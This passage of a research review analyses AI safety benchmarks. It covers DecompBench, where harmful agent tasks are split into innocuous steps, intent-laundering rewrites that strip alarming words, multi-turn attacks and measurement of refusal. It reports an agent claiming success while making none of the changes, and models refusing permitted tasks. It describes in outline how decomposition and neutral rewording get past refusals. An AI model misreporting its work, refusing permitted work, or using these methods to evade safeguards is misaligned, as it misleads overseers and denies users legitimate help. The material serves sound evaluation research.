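The same holds for the other agents. Refusals account for 2.8% to 32.1% of the split tasks that did not fully succeed, and Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the rest to limited capability. Agents sent malformed commands, couldn't find the right table or ran out of steps. Misuse of a service was the most common cause for four of the seven agents, though no single cause explained more than 30% of any agent's execution failures. In one case, GPT-5-mini misread a reply and passed the wrong value to every later step. It reported success throughout,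 and only a check of the environment showed that it had made none of the required changes.

An agent can be willing and competent at nearly every step and still fail many tasks. If it has a 94% chance of completing each of six independent steps, it will complete all six only 69% of the time. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's execution failures, the first error came in the last third of the steps, after the agent had already done much of what the attacker wanted. GPT-5-mini passed 87.4% of all checkpoints in split tasks, but its full-success rate was 68.3%, so the success rate leaves out a good deal of partial harm.

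Claude Opus 5's success rate on split tasks is about 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's, but this gap overstates the difference in refusals. Only about 8 of those points come from additional refusals, and the other 17 come from additional execution failures. After reading some of the records, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to overthinking. If they are right, a later version that overthinks less could be more dangerous even if it refuses just as often.

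As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, that had been altered so it no longer refuses. It refused none of the 253 tasks but also completed none, so its attack success rate was 0%. Claude Opus 5 had the same rate, but it refused 96.4% of the tasks. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model refused a task or was unable to complete it.

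The opposite mistake is to count every response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) defines attack success rate as the share of harmful runs whose final response doesn't refuse. Under a similar rule, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 on the split tasks in DecompBench would be about 85% instead of 42.7%.

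Some of the execution failures may be caution, though. DecompBench counts only explicit refusals, so it puts an agent that does something safer without saying so in the same category as one that mistypes a command. When Steinberg and Gal openly asked OpenAI's coding agents for a security flaw, the agents mostly wrote secure code without refusing. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a response may both plead inability and object to the harm, and it reports the two separately, along with their overlap. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), another benchmark for agents, has an additional measure for runs that end inconclusively because a tool failed. The 67.9% to 97.2% of failures that Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to capability is therefore best read as an upper limit.

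### Does splitting also make the task easier?

The whole and split versions differ in how much planning they require, as well as in how openly they reveal the goal. GPT-4o wrote the whole tasks to describe only the desired result, so the agent has to work out the steps itself. In the split version, the steps are already planned, and the agent receives one small job at a time. The agent could therefore succeed more often on the split version even if it never refused either one.

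Research on ordinary tasks doesn't settle how large this effect should be. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a well-documented, often exponential fall in performance as tasks get longer, and argues for dividing them into very small pieces. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) finds that agents often handle most individual tool calls correctly but still fail the whole task. Other results suggest that dividing tasks helps less, or not at all. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), agents operating phone apps succeeded 37.8% of the time without a list of sub-goals and 40.9% with one. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that performance dropped by 30% to 40% on average when the instructions arrived gradually over one conversation. None of these studies matches DecompBench's design, in which each step is self-contained and arrives in a new session.

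In DecompBench, the five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic never fully completed a whole task, even in the 205 attempts they did not refuse (a count calculated from the published percentages). When they didn't refuse a split task, they completed it between 50% and 73% of the time. If refusal had been the only obstacle to completing whole tasks, at least some of the 205 attempts should have succeeded. The simplest explanation is that whole tasks are much harder to carry out, although the agents may have held back without saying so, or the whole tasks they didn't refuse may have been unusually difficult.

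Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted most of the tasks in both forms, so its results allow a rough estimate of how much of the increase in success came from easier execution. Among the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed about 21% of the whole ones and 33% of the split ones. If splitting had removed its refusals and changed nothing else, its overall success rate would have risen from 15.7% to about 20%, but it rose to 32.0%. Easier execution therefore explains nearly three-quarters of the increase, assuming that the tasks it refused were no harder than the others. The share could be quite different for a model that refuses more.

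The fall in the refusal rate is therefore a direct measurement, and easier steps can't explain it. The rise in the success rate combines the effects of fewer refusals and easier work, which the design doesn't separate, so it doesn't measure how much safety training stopped working. The total rise still matters to anyone worried about misuse, because an attacker gains from both effects.

Kothamasu and colleagues ran the weak Llama model only on whole tasks. Running it on the split tasks as well could have helped here, because it had no refusals to lose, so any rise from 0% would have come from easier execution. A strong model with its refusals removed would be an even better control, if it were given the tasks in both forms. Harmless tasks with the same structure would also work, much like the harmless goals in Fu and colleagues' test.

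*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) shows what such controls can reveal, although it doesn't divide tasks into separate requests. It has 1,000 families of four tasks. The tasks in each family share the same tools and workflow but differ in whether they look risky and whether the agent has permission to do them. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, so much of its apparent good judgement may be general caution. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the permitted, risky-looking tasks, while a version with its restrictions removed completed 90.2%, so the ordinary version could evidently have done many of the tasks it left undone.

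The weakest model in AgentBoundary, SmolLM3-3B, acted safely on 78.7% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine. But it completed only 4.6% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, and across all four kinds of task it did the right thing 2.6% of the time. Its safety score is therefore probably due more to failing at tasks than to declining harmful ones. DecompBench has no permitted tasks, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol refuses more split tasks because it recognises harm or because it refuses more tasks of every kind.

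### Comparison with two older agent benchmarks

Two earlier benchmarks come closest to DecompBench. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 356 tasks with real software tools and simulated colleagues. In some tasks the user is malicious, and in others the user means well but the task can go wrong. The benchmark doesn't systematically split up harmful goals. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark called MT-AgentRisk by spreading each of 365 single-request tasks over two to seven conversation turns. Most of those tasks came from older benchmarks, including OpenAgentSafety.

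Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on all of MT-AgentRisk and on the 99 OpenAgentSafety tasks that the researchers classed as having a malicious user. Each cell gives the refusal rate, then the attack success rate.

| Benchmark | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentSafety, as released | 24.2% / 58.6% | 29.3% / 30.3% | 11.1% / 65.7% |
| MT-AgentRisk, whole | 46.0% / 32.6% | 54.5% / 31.8% | 20.3% / 29.6% |
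| MT-AgentRisk, spread over turns | 24.4% / 48.5% | 19.5% / 44.7% | 7.4% / 50.7% |
| DecompBench, whole | 88.3% / 0% | 90.4% / 0% | 23.8% / 15.7% |
| DecompBench, split | 5.7% / 68.3% | 6.2% / 68.1% | 1.8% / 32.0% |

In both benchmarks that test each task whole and split into steps, agents refuse the split version less often, but the size of the drop differs greatly. GPT-5-mini's refusal rate falls by about 22 points in MT-AgentRisk and 83 in DecompBench. Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that their whole tasks are more harmful and their steps less harmful because they designed the tasks to be split from the start.

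Their explanation is plausible, but other differences could produce the same pattern. The instructions for writing DecompBench's whole tasks called for direct wording that names the harmful act, so their harm may be more obvious without being more severe. That would raise the refusal rate on whole tasks and widen the gap. MT-AgentRisk is also designed for a single conversation, in which the agent can look back at earlier turns, whereas DecompBench clears the history. Only 30.4% of MT-AgentRisk's tasks break the goal into parts, while the others leave it intact and approach it indirectly. Running DecompBench's steps in one continuous conversation would show how much the cleared history contributes.

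In one respect, MT-AgentRisk gives better evidence that fewer refusals lead to more successful attacks. Its whole tasks are easier, so agents can often complete them when they don't refuse. In Li and colleagues' own tests of six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44.7% of the whole tasks and refused 43.6%. When the tasks were spread over several turns, its refusal rate fell by 28.1 points and its success rate rose by 27.1. Its share of execution failures barely changed, as expected if most of the tasks it stopped refusing became successes. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the least, with refusals down by 6.0 points and successes up by 8.8. Across the six models, success rose by an average of 16 points. That is far less than in DecompBench, but probably less of the rise comes from splitting making the tasks easier to execute.

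Execution failures also complicate the older benchmarks. Li and colleagues classified 302 runs that ended in neither refusal nor success and traced 74% of them to technical errors. In OpenAgentSafety, 35% to 49% of tasks failed before the agent could do harm. Vijayvargiya and colleagues exclude those runs when they calculate the rate of unsafe behaviour, which ranged from 49% of the remaining tasks for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini. This prevents an agent from being counted as safe because it couldn't log in to a website, but it also means that each model's score is based on a different set of tasks.

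### Single runs, model judges and one framework

Kothamasu and colleagues ran the three smaller agents three times and the other four once. In the repeated runs, success rates on split tasks had standard deviations of 1.8 to 3.8 points. For a single run on 253 tasks, sampling error alone gives a margin of roughly six points either way. That is too small to explain the 77- to 84-point falls in refusal, but large enough to make the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 uncertain. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 253 tasks come from only 101 seeds and the repeated runs split each task into the same steps.

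GPT-4o wrote the tasks, divided them and judged some of the outcomes, but the scores don't depend mainly on its judgment. Fixed rules alone decide 74.9% of the checkpoints. GPT-4o helps decide the other 259, about one per task, and its judgments matched a researcher's on 91.3% of a sample of 150. If GPT-4o was wrong 8.7% of the time, and every error turned a failed attack into a successful one, the success rate would be about 9 points too high. Splitting the tasks raised the success rate by at least 42.7 points for each of the six agents that usually refused whole tasks. Errors of that size would matter more for Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose success rate rose by only 16.3 points.

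Model judges can do much worse on records of agents' runs. In a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs in OpenAgentSafety, human raters classed 71.7% as unsafe and 20.7% as execution failures, while the GPT-4.1 judge classed 35.9% as unsafe and 42.4% as execution failures. The judge often classed a run as a failure because of a superficial error message, even when the agent had gone on to reach the risky part of the task. Li and colleagues found that human raters agreed with their judge on 93.5% of sampled runs, but the judge had already marked all of those runs as complete, so this figure doesn't measure how often it missed a completed task.

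All three benchmarks also use OpenHands, and the choice of framework can change the results considerably. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,653 harmful tasks made up of individually plausible steps, with a model as the judge. Attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B succeeded 57.8% of the time in Claude Code, 64.1% in OpenClaw and 74.7% in IFlow. Attacks on Kimi-K2 succeeded far less often in Claude Code (24.6%) than in OpenClaw (71.1%), but attacks on its successor, Kimi-K2.5, succeeded more often in Claude Code (78.3%) than in OpenClaw (50.0%). A company that runs one of DecompBench's seven models in a different framework can't assume that the published success rate, or even the ranking, will still hold.

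## Do the standard datasets test for harm or for alarming words?

Splitting a harmful request tends to remove its most alarming words as well as the open statement of its goal. A model that had learned to refuse those words, but little else about harm, would do well on AdvBench and badly when the same requests were split. Most of the models Fu and colleagues tested showed this pattern. Maya's chatbot could have the same problem. If it refuses even to recommend a film about a surprise party, it is probably reacting to the words, so its refusal of her brother's open request is weak evidence that it would recognise his plan.

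In *Intent Laundering* (2026), Shahriar Golchin and Marc Wetter audited AdvBench and HarmBench for reliance on alarming wording. When they removed that wording from AdvBench requests, the mean attack success rate (ASR) of ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. They conclude that such datasets mostly measure how sensitive models are to wording. The result is good evidence that a low ASR on these datasets doesn't carry over to requests phrased in other ways. It is weaker evidence that the words themselves cause the refusals, because the rewriting changed other things too.

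Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells data services and so has a commercial interest in the idea that free public datasets aren't good enough. That doesn't make their numbers wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at their checks.

### Alarming words and near-duplicates

Golchin and Wetter expect a real attacker to hide the harmful purpose, construct the request carefully to get past safeguards, and produce something unlike the prompts that models ordinarily receive. In *The AI safety illusion*, an article on Labelbox's website, Golchin (2026) argues that even unsophisticated attackers know to avoid incriminating language. This is plausible, but the audit doesn't compare the datasets with records of real misuse, and presumably some people do ask openly.

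Judging a list of goals by the three properties is also slightly unfair. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately left different phrasings of the same behaviour out of HarmBench because they regard rephrasing as part of the attack method. The criticism is fairer when a tester submits the list as written and treats the refusal rate as a measure of safety against attackers.

Golchin and Wetter listed the 40 most frequent words and short phrases in the two datasets combined, and many were overtly negative or sensitive. They call such wording "triggering cues". The term covers words that are negative anywhere, such as "steal", and phrases that are alarming only beside a harmful request, such as "without getting caught". The frequency count shows that these cues are common, but any list of openly harmful requests would contain many of them, and a count can't show whether models depend on them.

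They measured duplication by turning each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing every pair:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the embeddings of two requests, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench requests are near-identical to another one. The share is over 70% at 0.9 and more than 11% even at 0.99.

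These percentages are hard to interpret on their own, so Golchin and Wetter made the same calculation for GSM8K, a dataset of mathematics word problems. They drew random samples of the same size as each safety dataset, because an item in a larger set is more likely to have a close match. The mathematics problems were much less alike, so size alone doesn't explain this much repetition. But word problems usually tell different stories, whereas the safety requests are short commands that often begin with the same words. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should reduce the effect of these shared openings, but a list of short harmless commands would still have been a better baseline.

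There is little doubt that AdvBench is repetitive. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates using manual and automated checks and counted only 58 unique behaviours. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that many of its prompts differed only superficially. The repetition may come from how Zou and colleagues made the dataset. They wrote 50 harmful behaviours, then repeatedly showed a language model five of them and had it produce ten more in the same style. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing and found that AdvBench was nonetheless the most reused dataset.

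If 30 of 100 requests are versions of the same one, a model can reach a 30% refusal rate just by learning to refuse that one. The score will also look more precise than it is, because the usual margins of error treat the 100 requests as independent. The interval that Fu and colleagues calculated from the first 100 AdvBench requests is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

For their own test, Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of duplicates at the 0.9 threshold, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests. The same rule removed none of HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours, so the complaint about duplication applies mainly to AdvBench. The 207 is still far more than 58, which suggests that some goals still appear several times in the test.

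### Ten models, with the alarming wording removed

Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request in neutral language and move it to an invented setting, and told it to keep the harmful intent and all the relevant details. They gave the original and rewritten requests to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and GLM 5.1. They did the same with StrongREJECT, leaving out 25 prompts that come from AdvBench and using Claude Sonnet 4 in place of Sonnet 3.7.

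GPT-5.1 also judged the responses, rating how unsafe each one was on a five-point scale. For the rewritten requests, it separately rated how practical the content would be in the real world. An attack with an original request succeeded if the response got one of the top three ratings for unsafety. An attack with a rewritten request also needed one of the top three ratings for practicality. The table gives averages over the ten models.

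| Dataset | Requests tested | ASR, original | ASR, rewritten | Rated unsafe, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 88.16% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 80.65% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 88.40% |

Every model did much worse on the rewritten requests. The smallest rise in attack success rate (ASR) was Grok 4's on HarmBench, from 36% to 80%, and no model's ASR on any rewritten dataset was below 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ASR on AdvBench rose from 0% to 95.65%. In February 2026, Golchin reported similar results from an earlier version of the test, with ASR rising from about 5% to 87% on AdvBench and from about 14% to 80% on HarmBench.

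The StrongREJECT result is useful because Golchin and Wetter developed their method on the other two datasets. The low starting point partly reflects how Souly and colleagues selected the prompts, but their selection could hardly explain a rise of more than 80 points.

Golchin and Wetter also gave the models little opportunity to reason, turning reasoning off or setting it low where they could because they thought the task didn't need it. More reasoning helped some models in Fu and colleagues' test, so it might have helped here too. The ten models don't include Claude Opus 5 or any GPT-5 model, and the size of the effect in those models is an open question.

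### Is it still the same request?

The main objection is that a request about an invented setting may no longer be a request for the original harm. If so, the model may be right to answer it, and the high attack success rate (ASR) is a fault of the test. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the broader problem of jailbreak tests whose "harmful" prompts are not harmful. Even if the harmful intent survives the rewriting, the answer may be too specific to the invented setting to be useful. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that attacks which get past a model's safeguards often make its output less useful, although *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that this loss is substantially smaller in more capable models.

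Golchin and Wetter address this question in their scoring. The judge rates each response against the goal of the original request, so a response that serves some other purpose should get a safer rating. The practicality scale is meant to catch answers that are useless outside the invented setting. Three human experts rated a sample of 100 responses. Their majority verdict matched the judge's on 90% of the sample for safety and 94% for practicality, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 82% and 77%.

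These checks make it unlikely that most of the successes are empty, particularly the safety ratings, which the experts largely confirmed. The practicality check is much weaker than it looks. The judge accepted at least 98% of the unsafe responses as practical on average, and dropping the requirement would have raised the mean ASR by no more than 1.6 points on any dataset. Nearly every unsafe answer may really have been usable, but the standard was also generous. The judge was told to consider every direction in which someone could adapt the content, and the lowest passing rating covers material that needs noticeable reworking first. When almost every answer passes, high agreement with the experts isn't very informative either, since a judge that called everything practical might agree with them about as often.

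None of these checks compares the rewritten requests directly with the originals. One could show people only the rewritten version and ask them what its author wants. If they couldn't identify the harmful goal, it would be hard to fault a model for missing it. The same model also did the rewriting and the judging, so it might score a response as serving a goal that other readers wouldn't find there.

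*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) points out that when an innocent user and a malicious one send the same text, the text cannot reveal their different intents. Its user study tested seven such requests. For each of five, fewer than 35% of people were inclined to refuse, while for each of the other two, which related to pornography and bomb making, more than 65% were. People evidently consider the possible damage as well as the wording. If most people would answer a rewritten request, the ASR still shows what an attacker could obtain, but it is poor evidence that the model misjudged the request.

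Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether a model complied with a request and whether its output could cause harm. Golchin and Wetter have better evidence of potential harm than of compliance. Their judge and the human experts found harmful material in the responses, which remains a problem however one reads the requests.

### Evidence from smaller changes

The rewriting changed at least the alarming words, the open statement of the goal, and the setting. Golchin and Wetter report results only for all the changes together, so we can't tell from their test how much of the rise comes from changing the words. Other researchers have changed fewer things at a time.

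*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested 647 requests at three levels of bluntness on one model, Gemma-4-31B, and sampled eight responses to each. The model answered at least once for 1.9% of the requests in their bluntest form, 11.0% in the middle form and 52.6% in the most indirect form. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request. For 86% of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered when softer, both graders rated at least one answer harmful, which counters the objection that an indirect request is simply a milder one. So Golchin and Wetter's main finding doesn't depend on their particular method. But the softer versions also express the goal less directly, so this test doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the words themselves.

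*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measures the effect of wording by changing one word at a time in requests to eight models of up to 27 billion parameters. Adding a single unrelated, harm-associated word to requests that the models had answered raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 points. Replacing one word with a synonym in harmless requests that a model had refused lowered the rate by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word that the model didn't react to changed the rate by at most 2 points. Since the request stays the same, the words must have some effect of their own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety tests should control for vocabulary, because a refusal rate depends on which words the prompts contain.

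Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that trigger words had very little effect on whether models refused AdvBench requests. One small model refused 100% of the requests both with and without such words, and another refused 66% with them and 59% without. The first result is weak evidence because that model had no room to refuse more, but the second had plenty of room and the gap was still only 7 points. The requests without trigger words still state a harmful goal openly. If trigger words have as little effect on larger models, much of the rise that Golchin and Wetter found comes from obscuring the goal, and the vocabulary matters less than they conclude.

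A model that relies on wording should also refuse harmless requests that sound alarming, and some models do. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) paired 150 harmful prompts with harmless counterparts. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained by a standard method refused 94.67% of the harmless prompts, almost the same rate as for the harmful ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms associated with attacks and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that this happens because the harmful examples used in safety training also contain harmless wording, which a model can learn to associate with refusal.

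Newer models are much better in this respect, at least on familiar tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, six recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, though they refused 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. The XSTest figures count against the idea that a single alarming word is enough to make a current model refuse. But they don't show that these models recognise a harmful goal in neutral language, because a developer can train a model to refuse fewer harmless prompts without making it better at recognising the harmful ones it used to miss.

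### What this means for split requests

Each of Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests contained the whole task, so their results can't show whether a model can combine fragments or keep track of a plan over several messages. But the results do suggest another explanation for some failures on split requests. The model may have combined the pieces correctly and then failed to object because nothing in the result sounded alarming.

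Three models appear in both Golchin and Wetter's test and Fu and colleagues'. On short split prompts made from AdvBench, 65% of responses from Gemini 3 Pro, 67% from GPT-4o mini and 92% from Gemini 2.5 Flash were unsafe. On the rewritten AdvBench requests, which weren't split, the models' ASRs were 83%, 89% and 96%, respectively. The exact differences don't mean much because the scoring rules differ, and Fu and colleagues' is stricter. But these models evidently miss a harmful goal or go along with it even when it isn't split up.

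The success of Fu and colleagues' safety reminder fits this explanation fairly well. Alarming words may normally prompt the model to check for harm, as the reminder does. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain everything, because many of the sets of fragments hinted at harm and models often complied anyway.

The explanation is less useful for DecompBench, because an agent that got better at recognising neutrally worded goals still wouldn't see the requests from its other sessions.

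To separate the effect of wording from that of splitting, a tester could prepare each goal in three versions: whole and openly worded, whole and neutrally worded, and split and neutrally worded. The setting would have to stay the same across versions, and independent readers would have to confirm that the goal did too. Suppose the attack success rates were 2%, 50% and 60%. The first and last versions would differ by 58 points, but splitting would account for only 10 of them. A developer who had seen only those two rates might spend a lot of effort teaching the model to connect fragments, even though most of the failures would occur without splitting.

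## Does a refusal score measure a single tendency to refuse?

A refusal rate treats every refusal as evidence of the same tendency. If models had one general tendency to refuse harmful requests, a high score on openly harmful requests would be a reason to expect refusals of split ones too. But if refusals depend on several tendencies, a model could be strong in the one a benchmark tests and weak in the one needed to refuse split requests.

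In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (October 2026) looked for a single tendency to refuse in 81 models' HarmBench results and did not find one. This is largely because HarmBench mixes requests for copyrighted text with requests for dangerous help. Without the copyright requests, the evidence for separate tendencies is weaker. Many models also now refuse nearly all openly harmful requests, so their scores hardly differ. This is a bigger problem for predicting how they handle requests that split harmful intent across instructions.

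### Construct validity and saturation

A test has construct validity if it measures the attribute it is said to measure. Stewart and colleagues use a strict definition from psychometrics, the study of mental tests. It requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. An exam that adds marks for spelling and arithmetic produces a usable total, but that total doesn't measure a single skill, and two pupils with the same total may be good at different things.

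"Harmful refusal" is a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues looked for this attribute in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that runs models on five datasets and reports an average. Four of the datasets could plausibly measure it: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful prompts in XSTest. HELM's developers combine these four into a harmfulness score, but they don't propose such an attribute.

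Three of the four turned out to be saturated, which means that almost every model passes almost every item. Their mean pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94, so they barely separate the models. HarmBench's was 0.67, and it was the only one with enough variation to analyse. (That figure isn't a refusal rate. Two language models judged each response, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only if both gave it a perfect safety score.)

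Saturation depends on which models are tested and how many prompts are used. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on 1,000 AnthropicRedTeam prompts. Some differences between these high scores are still meaningful, since a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one. On 100 prompts, the same rates would give about four failures and none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

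### How item response theory works

If models do much worse on one group of requests than on another, the first group may be harder, or it may depend on a different tendency. Item response theory is a statistical method for telling these apart. It estimates how difficult each request is and checks whether the models that do well on one group also do well on the other.

In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

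P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, meaning its tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.

Suppose an item has a difficulty (b) of 1 and a discrimination (a) of 1.5. For a model with an ability (θ) of 2, a(θ − b) is 1.5 × (2 − 1) = 1.5, so the probability of passing is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. A model with an ability of 0 has about an 18% chance of passing. If the discrimination were only 0.2, the chances would be about 55% and 45%, and the item would hardly distinguish the two models.

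The formula also shows why saturated tests are uninformative. The information an item gives about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of passing. An item that the model passes 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are tested, so an item that separates today's models may not separate next year's.

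A statistician can allow for several tendencies by giving each model several abilities and letting different items depend on different ones. If the extra abilities improve predictions of held-out responses, a single ability was probably not enough.

### One dimension or several?

Stewart and colleagues applied this test to 81 models and 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each statistical description to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden ones. They did this with five random splits.

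They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the description gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. Predicting an 80% chance of a pass gives a loss of 0.22 if the model passes and 1.61 if it fails. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

| Statistical description | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
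| One ability, all items equally discriminating | 0.330 |
| One ability, two-parameter formula | 0.470 |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing for each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten unnamed abilities | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three named abilities: standard, contextual and copyright items | 0.258 |
| Seven named abilities, one for each category of harm | 0.255 |

The best description with one ability scored 0.322, and the one with three named abilities scored 0.258, where lower is better. This means the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from about 72% to 77%. The three-ability description did better in all five splits. Seven abilities did only slightly better than three, so the results don't establish how many tendencies there are.

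The fitting procedure probably failed to find a good solution for the two-parameter formula, which makes its 0.470 suspect. That formula includes the equally discriminating version as a special case, so it should fit the training responses at least as well, but the published fit statistics imply that it fitted them much worse. The fair comparison is with 0.322.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the copyright items. Across models, ability on standard items correlated at 0.785 with ability on contextual items, while ability on copyright items correlated at only 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. If Maya's family also forbade their chatbot to print the lyrics of a certain birthday song, a chatbot that had never learnt the song would always obey,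 but this would be no evidence about whether it would refuse to plan a party.

When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, the log-loss was 0.293 with one ability and 0.278 with separate abilities for standard and contextual items. Separate abilities still gave a lower log-loss in every split, but the gain was only 0.015, compared with 0.064 when the copyright items were included. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish two distinct tendencies. Contextual items include a passage the model must read, so some of the remaining difference may reflect reading ability rather than refusal. The smaller gain is the relevant result for readers concerned mainly with dangerous requests, and it suggests tendencies that are closely related but not identical.

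The audit also depends on HELM's scoring. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the audit with HarmBench's original classifier, and a looser passing rule might have produced a different pattern. The newest models in the audit are from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Do different developers' models fail on different items?

If one tendency explained every response, two models with the same amount of it would have the same chance of passing any given item, whichever company had made them. Stewart and colleagues tested this with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the companies within each band, using the ratio

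α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N).

In each band, A and B are the numbers of OpenAI models that passed and failed the item, C and D are the same numbers for Anthropic, and N is the total. The sums run over the three bands. A ratio of 1 means similarly able models from the two companies have equal odds of passing.

To set a threshold for how far from 1 an item had to be before it was flagged, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no difference between the companies. They chose the threshold so that only 5% of the simulations would flag any items. When they matched models on a single ability for all of HarmBench, 13 of the 398 items exceeded the threshold. When they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items, only one did. This drop would be expected if the differences came from adding unlike items together. For instance, two models might have had the same total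 because one avoided copyrighted text and the other refused dangerous requests.

Some differences between the companies probably remain, even though using three separate scores instead of one cut the number of flagged items from 13 to 1. With a looser threshold, set for each item separately, 94 items were flagged under the single score and 50 under the three separate ones, compared with about 20 expected by chance. A further check by category of harm still flagged two cybercrime items at the strict threshold.

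Stewart and colleagues also point out that they estimated the separate abilities from the same items they were testing. If a company's models were unusually good at refusing contextual requests, the estimate of contextual ability would absorb that difference and the test wouldn't detect it. The groups are also small, and models from one company aren't independent examples because they share training methods. The test supports the case against a single score, but it can't show that the companies' models refuse in the same way.

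### How well do refusal benchmarks agree?

Another test for a single tendency is whether different refusal benchmarks rank models in the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Correlations between refusal benchmarks varied widely and were often near or below zero. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed much more consistently.

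Some of this disagreement comes from the test format. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests, not with refusal benchmarks that ask for a written answer. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Desai and colleagues also say that weak correlations needn't mean the benchmarks are badly made, since refusal may have several parts.

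Similar tests can agree closely. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found a correlation of 0.89 between 134 models' estimated abilities on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another list of harmful requests. AdvBench was grouped separately, with a benchmark of health questions. This might mean that AdvBench measures something else, but the grouping could equally be due to how responses were judged, since AdvBench and the health benchmark were the only two of the eight that used a simple text-matching rule.

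Both audits found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations of −0.77 to −0.67 between scores on the two harmful-request lists and scores on a test of answering harmless requests. A high refusal rate therefore partly reflects general strictness, which a developer can increase without making a model better at recognising harm.

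A refusal rate can count both a model's own refusals and prompts blocked by its provider's filter. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the filter for Claude Opus 5 stopped 18.6% of JailbreakBench's harmful prompts, and the model itself refused about 70%.

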